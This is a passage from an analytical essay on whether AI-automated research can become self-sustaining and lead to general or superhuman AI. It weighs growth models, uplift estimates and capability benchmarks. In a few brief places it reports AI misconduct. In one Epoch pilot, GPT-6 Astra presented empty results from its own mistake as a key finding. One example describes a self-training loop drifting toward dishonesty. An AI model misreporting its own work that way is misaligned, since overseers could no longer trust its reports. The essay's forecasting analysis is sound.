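At φ = +0.1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7%, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. Relative to the first doubling, the times form the series 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + …, which adds up to about 15. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would be complete within seven and a half years. At φ = −0.1, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so A keeps growing forever but its growth rate falls.

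| φ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings* | Time for all doublings* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 93% | 7.5 | About 15 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | Unlimited |
| −0.1 | 107% | 13.9 | Unlimited |

*As a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

The two cases differ completely in the long run but only slightly at the start. Ten doublings, which make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, take less than twice as long at φ = −0.1 as at φ = +0.1. The first three doublings would take about 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months at φ = +0.1, and about 6, 6.4 and 6.9 months at φ = −0.1. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration depend heavily on the method, so nobody could reliably detect a difference that small in today's data. For the next few years, the length of the first doubling may matter more than the sign of φ.

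### Whether labour can replace chips

In the formula, extra labour always helps by the same proportion, however few chips there are. In practice, a thousand extra researchers may have to wait for other people's experiments to finish. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is a set of interviews with AI researchers, most of whom named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

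Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, but that limit can be low or high. Suppose labour and chips start out equally important. At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour could only double the research effort. At σ = 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting effort, which is so high that it would hardly matter for the first few years.

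Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can replace people with chips, it should buy many more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. They got σ = 2.58, so labour and chips looked like good substitutes.

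They then counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, because researchers at leading companies often need to test ideas on models near the size of the newest one, and those models keep growing. This gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

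An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a company buys five times as much research computing per employee. Measured using the amount of computing, σ is 2.3, because the company responded strongly to the lower price. But suppose its largest models also need five times as much computing. Each employee can then run only as many frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Measured using the number of experiments, σ is zero, because the company did not cut back when they became more expensive.

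φ depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do the work of chips as well as its own, so φ is a + b − h. If σ is exactly 1, φ is a − h, as in the model above. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and φ approaches −h. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

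Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, though it needs to measure that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The true ratio wouldn't affect the results if it had stayed constant, but it probably changed. The first estimate has better data but fails a check. If it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it changed the result enormously.

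The data also end before AI did much research. Human researchers may need large experiments because they can't predict from small ones what will work at full size. If AI became much better at such predictions, each chip would support more research, and the historical σ would be a poor guide.

Chips for training could limit progress too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year on the largest models but only 1.5-fold on small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore bring little benefit until a company has more computing power. But researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they were building large models. If computing power were fixed, they might look for different ideas.

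### How strong the feedback is now

A laboratory with better algorithms can run more copies of the same AI, or it can use the same chips to train a more capable one. Cunningham and colleagues model the second option. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(growth in A per unit of growth in research effort) × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in A) > 1

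They set the first quantity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each seem to have tripled every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling A adds about 4.5 points. To meet the condition, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

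The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift after a rise of about 16 points, or 9% per point. At that rate, doubling A raises research effort by only about 48%. If research effort and the growth rate of A rise in proportion, φ would be about −0.44 in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

However, the calculation is rough enough that different inputs could reverse the result. Their paper also lists a newer estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made total research effort grow ninefold a year while efficiency only tripled,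 the threshold would rise to about 31%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools changed a lot. If the uplift was 1.4 after the first eight points and 4 after the next eight, each of the later points raised it by about 13%, which is almost enough. The calculation also combines the uplift that staff reported for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

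A better measurement would compare people who use a newer model with people who use an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

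Under the 15% rule, a 1.8-fold gain in research effort is enough only if the newer model scores less than about four points higher. One coding task doesn't represent all of AI research, and the gain in total research effort would be smaller because experiments need chips as well as people. But the pilot measures the effect of a better model directly, which surveys of AI users mostly don't.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the effects of running more copies of an AI and making the copies smarter together. Greater capability lets AI take over more kinds of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more work on the tasks it already does. Both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. This makes sense, since millions of copies that can't do one essential task would have to wait for the people who can, while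 a highly capable AI that is too expensive to run would get little done.

Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is at the borderline. In simulations that drew the uncertain values at random, 49% of runs ended in self-sustaining acceleration. A model should give roughly that result when the data can't settle the question, so it is weak evidence that the real chance is 49%. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than any other factor.

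### When better AI pays for more chips

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues build on a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that drops this restriction. Better AI raises output and revenue, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together, because their strengths add up.

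If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, as the 9% estimate implies, the other loops must supply at least 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If each extra point on the index let a company spend 7% more on training chips, that alone would supply about 0.45, but nobody has measured how much spending rises per point. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors pay for much of their spending, so their budgets depend partly on what investors expect.

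This kind of feedback would be slower than feedback through software, because it requires building chips, data centres and power stations. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The wider economy may also respond slowly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI capabilities to keep exploding but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% is more reasonable. Their forecast weakens the argument for feedback through the whole economy, but it is less relevant to a single AI company, which can increase its spending on chips many times over while the economy grows at 4%.

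### How short a cycle can get

At φ = +0.1, the model reaches infinite efficiency because it treats improvement as continuous. Real AI development happens in cycles, with each system helping to build the next. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time and proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinity would take infinitely many cycles. These fit into a finite period only if they get shorter fast enough. Halving the length each time is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are not, because their total length has no finite limit. If the cycles don't shorten fast enough, larger gains per cycle can't compensate. Even if every cycle squared the system's capability, it would grow extraordinarily fast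 but never become infinite.

An agent can already rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly while the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut the time for the whole process to nearly zero.

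Algorithms could still improve enormously even if research cycles had a minimum length. If φ is again +0.1 and the first doubling takes six months, with one doubling per cycle and no cycle shorter than a month, the acceleration would stop after about 26 doublings, or roughly six years. By then the algorithms would be about 67 million times as efficient, unless some other limit had stopped progress sooner. After that, efficiency would keep doubling every month.

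Ord therefore expects any explosion to be a period of acceleration between two steady rates of progress, the first set by human researchers and the second by machines. Progress would then level off near some ceiling. He also warns that even a steady tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

His analysis also implies that a value of φ measured over a finite period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the relationship may change later. A positive φ today is some evidence of continued acceleration, but it would also help to know whether φ is rising and how much shorter the cycles could become.

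### A reproduction number for improvements

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research:

R = (gain × share that survives) ÷ hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if none of it were lost. The share that survives is what remains after failed tests, slow reviews and ideas that nobody puts into the next model. Hardening is the productivity lost because the easier ideas are gone. For example, an improvement might offer a gain of 3%, of which half survives, and cause 2% hardening. R would be 0.75, so the effect would fade over successive cycles. If better testing and review raised the surviving share to 80%, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow. In the simple model, R is a ÷ h, so it is above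 1 exactly when φ is positive.

Adding chips or researchers speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change R. Anthropic could therefore double its pace while R stayed below 1. R could also be above 1 for some time before anyone noticed, because the effect starts small and builds over whole cycles. At R = 1.5 with a half-year cycle, a small lead would take at least ten months to double, however many researchers were working.

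Improvements can also pass between companies. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.8, and each gets a further 0.3 from the other's discoveries, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements build up across the pair even though neither company could sustain them alone. Someone studying only one company could miss this effect, and secrecy between companies would weaken it.

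Burtsev runs the model with several strengths of feedback. In the model, AGI is halfway to an assumed ceiling on capability, and ASI is 80% of the way.

| Strength of the gain | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, and Burtsev had no data from which to estimate the strength of the gain. Part of the contrast also comes from placing the ASI threshold close to the ceiling, where progress without feedback is so slow that the last stretch takes extremely long. Still, in the row for 0.5, AI reaches both thresholds sooner than it would without feedback, even though R stays below 1 throughout. In the row for 3, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI, but the lead gained in that brief period lasts.

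Acceleration can end similarly without a general ceiling on AI if AI improves only some parts of the process. For example, Recursive's GPU kernels score about three quarters of the theoretical optimum, so their score can rise by at most about a third. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to test and then must wait for progress on the rest. A new architecture could start another spurt by creating more easy ideas to try.

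### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

The models discussed so far start from the strength of the feedback. Cotra instead works backwards from METR's finding, in four steps, to estimate how much AI must already be helping researchers.

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress at Anthropic.
2. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
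3. Labour and experiment computing matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup then needs four to nine times the labour.
4. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so after several months the uplift must be higher still, perhaps about ten.

The similar figure that Anthropic's staff report informally is weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of their own speedup.

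The starting figure in the first step may be too high. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI causes only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The estimate that includes other companies' models is even lower. The table shows how the uplift in step 3 changes with this and other assumptions.

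| Assumption | Labour uplift needed, before step 4 |
|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 4 to 9 |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration | About 4 to 6 |
| AI causes 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration | About 2 to 3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | About 3.5 to 7 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 8 to 27 |
| Experiment computing grows in step with labour | 2 to 3 |

The second and third rows assume that algorithms account for half to two thirds of normal progress, the range that gives Cotra's 2.5 to 3. The last row applies Tadepalli's objection about extra chips for experiments. If labour can't easily replace experiments, the calculation may have no answer. For example, at σ = 0.5 with equal weights, even infinite labour wouldn't make algorithms improve three times as fast.

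Step 4 is the hardest to work out. Suppose that before the acceleration, companies kept progress steady by tripling their research inputs every year. At 2.5 times the pace, ideas get harder to find 2.5 times as fast, so inputs have to grow almost 16-fold a year (3^2.5). If hiring and chip purchases still only triple inputs, AI has to supply the remaining 5.2-fold increase. Since labour has half the weight, this increase requires 27 times as much labour each year.

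The uplift would start at about 6 (2.5²), pass ten after two months, and reach 19 after four months and about 170 after a year. If inputs had only been doubling each year, the uplift would be about 12 after four months and 50 after a year. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore plausible if AI has been driving the faster pace for only a few months, but hard to reconcile with a full year of it unless one of the other assumptions is wrong.

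Two ways of resolving the conflict have opposite implications for whether the acceleration will last. If Anthropic sped up its purchases of chips for experiments, less of the acceleration came from AI labour, and the pace might not last once those purchases slowed. But if new ideas are becoming harder to find more slowly than past spending suggests, h is lower and φ is higher, so progress is more likely to keep accelerating by itself.

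Experienced forecasters have recently been too cautious about the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose model gives labour a weight of 0.55, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most optimistic of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, so it would probably move later if the true speedup is nearer 1.3 than 1.7.

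## Judging whether faster AI research would produce general intelligence

An automated research loop improves what its evaluator measures, however fast it runs. A company could make AI training a thousand times as efficient and get models that write superb code but are no better at running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours. Whether faster research leads to general intelligence therefore depends on whether its gains extend to abilities the evaluator doesn't measure.

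AI methods developed for one task sometimes work on others. In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. It later also worked well on computer code, images and proteins.

### Three routes to AGI

One route is for the loop to find better general learning methods, as the transformer's designers did. The usual pre-training score, bits per byte, suits this route because it measures how well a model predicts text, which is a broad task. A model that gets better at predicting physics textbooks, court judgments and recipes has probably learned some physics, law and cooking, even if nobody tests it on them. So a loop that only lowers bits per byte could still make a model more widely capable.

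Text mostly records what people concluded, and much less often how they noticed that something was wrong, so better prediction of text may not supply the judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. Agents have also found few general methods, and none of the 153 runs in Prime Intellect's contest produced a fundamentally new one. A proponent can reply that existing methods are enough. If an automated research loop makes training twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice the effective compute, and models trained with more effective compute have so far improved in most subjects together.

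Another route is to build evaluators one field at a time. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. If AI could write reliable tests for accounting, architecture and town planning, the same method might work there too.

Training AI for one field after another might never produce general intelligence, because there would always be another field. A system trained for 500 jobs could still fail at a 501st that a person could learn. This matters less under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because a system could meet it by covering enough jobs. It would also matter less if AI could quickly build a good evaluator for any new field. AI seems bad at this so far. When models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers judged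 none of them useful.

The remaining route is for AI to learn research judgement and apply it in other fields. Deciding what evidence would answer a question, or when to give up on an approach, matters as much in medicine or history as in AI. A system that does this well might learn a new field the way a new researcher does, without anyone first building a test for that field.

Research gives a model little feedback to learn from. A model can practise on millions of coding problems with known answers, but a research project gives one result after days or weeks, and that result doesn't show which of the project's many decisions helped. What the model does learn may not carry over to other kinds of work. When Li and colleagues had one model revise another model's scaffold, the changes helped on similar tasks but brought no clear gain on unrelated ones.

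Models do carry some ability into unfamiliar settings, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A sequel came out this year, so the models had less training data about it. At the sequel's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, compared with about 95% for top human players. Astra can't have got all of those wins from memory, but games have fixed rules and clear outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence about research than about games.

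### How broad the newest models are

If any of these routes is working, models should be getting better at work that has no automatic test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, such as architecture, animation and product design, and the median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did, and people compare the two results. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

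The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, partly because of a stronger scaffold, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so agents are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a company could still train its models on similar freelance work, so the index can't show whether the rise reflects broad ability or a series of narrow ones.

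It also doesn't measure how much of the economy AI could run. The average project took 28.9 hours, far more than the median, so a few long projects make up much of the work, and 41.3% of the projects could be a much smaller share of the hours. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

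Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to a real job. Six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on data centres and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task with no human help. In October 2026, the leading models' work met 65% of Epoch's requirements. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

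A model can score 65% on average without producing any usable work. Suppose work on a task is usable only if it meets ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance per requirement rises to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. So the models could improve for a long time without replacing anyone, then take over many tasks within a short period.

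The failures were often due to poor judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index. These scores slightly understate progress, because Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them. For example, it removed making basic charts from the October test and now partly automates that step.

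Whether such a model counts as AGI again depends on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it fairly modestly as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Work that nobody can score

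Chen and colleagues find that models trained on their own output get better at tasks where someone can check the answers and worse at tasks where nobody can. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. A sceptic can conclude that faster research will produce AI that is brilliant at programming and mathematics but no better at anything else.

Mazeika and colleagues tried grading projects with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They had people judge each project as a whole instead, and in 2025 they thought no AI grader could do this.

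People who can't define good design can still recognise it, and a model could learn from their verdicts if they agree with each other. The index's graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but this may be weak evidence of a shared standard because hardly any AI work passed in 2025. If agreement means giving the same pass or fail, two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would have agreed 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random graders would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement today would be good evidence of a shared standard.

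The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is a partial answer to the sceptic, because none of those projects has an automatic score. Choosing what is worth evaluating is a harder problem, which Chen and colleagues separate from checking answers. A restaurant owner can measure perfectly how fast each dish reaches the table and never ask whether anyone nearby wants that kind of food. The index doesn't test this choice, because every project in it begins with a client who has already decided what to ask for.

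### Experiments that take real time

Another objection is that much of what people know came from the physical world, which doesn't speed up when AI does. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 322 proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, and 35 attached to their targets. That 11% success rate may be very useful to a biologist, but a laboratory still had to make and test all 322 proteins to find the 35.

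The time each experiment takes limits how often an automated research loop can build on earlier results. A loop with five-minute experiments can run about 105,000 in a year, one after another, while a loop testing a teaching method that takes a year to evaluate gets only one result. Running a thousand year-long trials at once gives better statistics, but none can build on the others' results until the year is over.

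How much slow experiments count against AGI depends on what AGI has to do. Mollick's definition leaves out the physical world entirely. On a broader definition, an AI has to plan laboratory work or choose a company's strategy as well as a person could. People also learn these things slowly, from a handful of experiences, so an AI that learned as much from each experience would not be at a disadvantage, and its copies could pool what they learned. Slow experiments are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will quickly cure diseases than to doubt that it could reach human level. They would matter more if AI kept needing far more examples than people do.

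### Loops that learn from their own output

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until only a howl is left. Similarly, AI agents with the same training that learn only from each other's work would converge on the same few ideas. The pre-training experiment in which two ideas came to fill 119 of 128 places fits this description.

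Chen and colleagues studied literary translation with nine language models and found that letting a model revise a draft mainly improved its fluency, style and terminology. Revision did much less for the accuracy of the meaning, and it made the text closer to how the revising model usually writes. Repeated revision of this kind can make work read better each time while leaving the original mistakes in place.

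Small errors can also build up. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark supposes that a method for making AI behave as intended is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If nothing repairs the errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

If an outside check removed half of all existing errors in each generation, accuracy would stay at about 99.9% indefinitely. AI research has such checks, because the results of a training run on real chips can contradict the model that proposed it. Accuracy decays in loops that get no outside feedback. But a check removes only the errors it can detect. For example, a system with excellent tests for code and none for honesty could keep writing reliable code while becoming less honest.

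Salvaggio goes further and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Each loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal for a particular task, and only that task improves. Today's models can't produce equally good signals for all their parts. On this view, there are many separate abilities, a few of which have good tests, rather than a single thing that gets better as a whole and then uses its greater intelligence to improve itself further.

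This is a serious problem for Good's picture of a single machine that redesigns itself. It is less serious for the version that AI companies are pursuing, in which one model helps to build a different one. A car industry has no self, but it can improve for a century if better cars, tools and engineers help make the next generation of each. So the useful part of Salvaggio's argument concerns which abilities improve. If coding keeps improving but the choice of experiments still holds up the research, the loop will stall.

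### Ideas that a search might miss

An automated research loop that changes current methods in small steps may never find an idea that is very different from them, however fast it runs. AGI might need such an idea, perhaps a way for a model to keep learning from experience after its training ends.

Clark's case for full automation is largely an answer to this worry. He gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved, and 30% for 2027. Big ideas like the transformer are rare, he argues. In between, the field advances by taking a system that works, making it larger, seeing what breaks, fixing that and making it larger again. Nearly all of this is engineering, and he points to a series of tests on which AI has been taking it over:

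| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench: 75 machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench: fine-tune small models | – | 25–28% (April 2026); human versions score 51% |

Clark gave 2027 only half the chance because, he wrote, AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, which weakens that reason, although he had already warned that mathematics might be unusually suited to AI. The tests in the table have a different weakness because they mostly measure whether an agent can repeat or tune something when the goal is already clear. The shadow evaluations suggest that choosing the evidence is much harder.

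Even if Clark is right about automation, AGI does not necessarily follow. If an AI builds its successor by scaling up today's methods, the successor will be only as general as those methods allow. That may be general enough, since models have become more general as they have grown. If it isn't, the automated researchers will have to find the missing idea. Clark says that if automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has a fundamental flaw. That seems too strong, because a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also delay automation.

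### General relativity from a library of 1911

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can have ideas of this kind. The test would be to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and ask it to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was already known. He had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The missing idea was that gravity is the curving of space and time.

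Mercury also shows how a search can go wrong. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. A research loop that made small changes to Newton's law and scored them by how well they predicted that orbit would have given Hall's change a perfect score and stopped, with nothing to prompt a search for a theory with curved space.

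A pass would be strong evidence that a model can reach a distant idea without having read it. The builders would have to keep later knowledge out, which is hard because a scanned book may have a modern preface, and people who know the answer might reveal it while training the model to follow instructions. The number of attempts also matters. If the model produced 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out Einstein's, the model would have shown that it could generate the idea, but not that it could recognise it. The model could in principle recognise the theory unaided, because general relativity gives the 43 arcseconds without any number to adjust, whereas Hall had to choose his exponent to fit.

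Passing this test would not show that a model can decide which problems are worth solving, because the question supplies the problem, whereas Einstein had to choose it himself. It would also be weak evidence of general ability, since a machine that discovered general relativity might be useless in a hospital or a courtroom.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail because it had learned too little. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a failure would not put the model below human level. The failure would be more informative if the same model could make smaller discoveries from the next few years, such as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, because a shortage of text would be a less likely explanation.

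### From human level to far beyond it

An AI that matched people at everything would not yet be ASI. The quickest way past human level is probably to run many copies of one AI. A company whose AI was as good as its best researcher could run thousands of copies day and night, and together they might do in a year what a human laboratory does in decades, even if no copy was cleverer than a person.

Thousands of copies of an AI are less useful than they seem if they all make the same mistakes, as Salvaggio's point about shared training suggests. Suppose each of 101 advisers is right 60% of the time. Their majority vote will be right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are identical copies that always agree.

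To become much better than people, a single system needs an evaluator that still works above human level. Some fields have one. The rules of Go determine who won, however strange the moves, so the program AlphaGo could learn from games against itself. In 2016 it played the famous Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. Similarly, a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if no person could have found it.

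Human graders can't keep evaluating AI work indefinitely as it improves. The Remote Labor Index has a second scale on which the professionals' work scores 1,000, and an AI scoring 1,400 would win ten comparisons for every one it lost. But people still have to decide which piece of work is better. Beyond a certain point, they could no longer tell a real improvement from one that only looks impressive, and a model trained on their judgments would learn to impress them. In some fields, the work can be judged by its outcomes instead, such as whether a forecast comes true or a business makes money, but that again means waiting for results.

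Some abilities also have limits. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that no method can reduce the exponent of matrix multiplication below 9/4. Where the best people are already close to such a limit, no machine can be far better than they are. We don't know how many important fields are like this. People don't seem to be near the limit in medicine or politics, but these fields may be hard partly because of events that no intelligence could predict.

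*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, a sudden leap to far greater ability. In March 2026, Lambert thought it was unclear which tasks models would master that year beyond coding and command-line work. The rise in the Remote Labor Index since then suggests that models can quickly become capable at a wider range of tasks. But it doesn't contradict his main argument, because nearly all of that rise was towards the level of a competent freelancer, where models can still learn from what people have already done. ASI would also have to be far ahead in nearly every field, so its arrival would depend on the fields where AI improves most slowly, which are probably those without good tests.

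## Designing tests that would separate the possible outcomes

Most of the evidence so far is consistent with several outcomes. A company whose research has doubled in pace may be at the start of a long acceleration or may have had a single jump. Its models may be improving at everything or only at work that a program can score. An observation helps distinguish two outcomes only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. For example, optimists and sceptics both expect AI to write most of an AI company's code, so news that it does shouldn't change either group's view.

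Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI progress will become self-sustaining, then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Imagine 1,000 worlds, with the claim true in 300 and false in 700. If the result appears in 60% of the true worlds and 20% of the false ones, it appears in 180 true worlds and 140 false ones. The claim is therefore true in 180 of the 320 worlds with that result, or about 56%. Rates of 90% and 30% would give the same answer because the result would still be three times as likely if the claim is true.

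Three independent results of that strength would raise the 30% to 92%, but evidence that results share should count only once. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift and the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues both start from METR's finding about Anthropic. A reader who has already counted that finding should give the estimate and the forecast weight only for what they add.

In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. They also said how various test results would change their estimates. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would have changed them little, because many forecasters expected such scores anyway. If AI beat human researchers at month-long,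 open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%. A change of that size is correct if the result is about 2.5 times as likely with the acceleration as without it. The experts' median would rise only from 20% to 20.5%.

### Five tests

| Test | Expected if the gains compound or spread | Expected if they don't | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old and a new agent each improve the same third agent | The new agent achieves more with the same computing power | Both achieve about the same | The new agent copies its own design |
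| Each model generation looks for hidden human methods | Newer models recover more of the human gains | Newer models do better only on published methods | Methods leak or vary in difficulty |
| A laboratory keeps its computing power fixed | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time | Doublings take as long as before, or longer | Ideas and models come in from outside |
| Chance decides which teams get the newest models | Those teams produce much better research | They write code faster but find little more | Teams drop out or share their work |
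| Outsiders test fields that no evaluator covered | Scores rise there too | Scores rise only in covered fields | The company trained on those fields separately |

### Whether improved agents are better at improving

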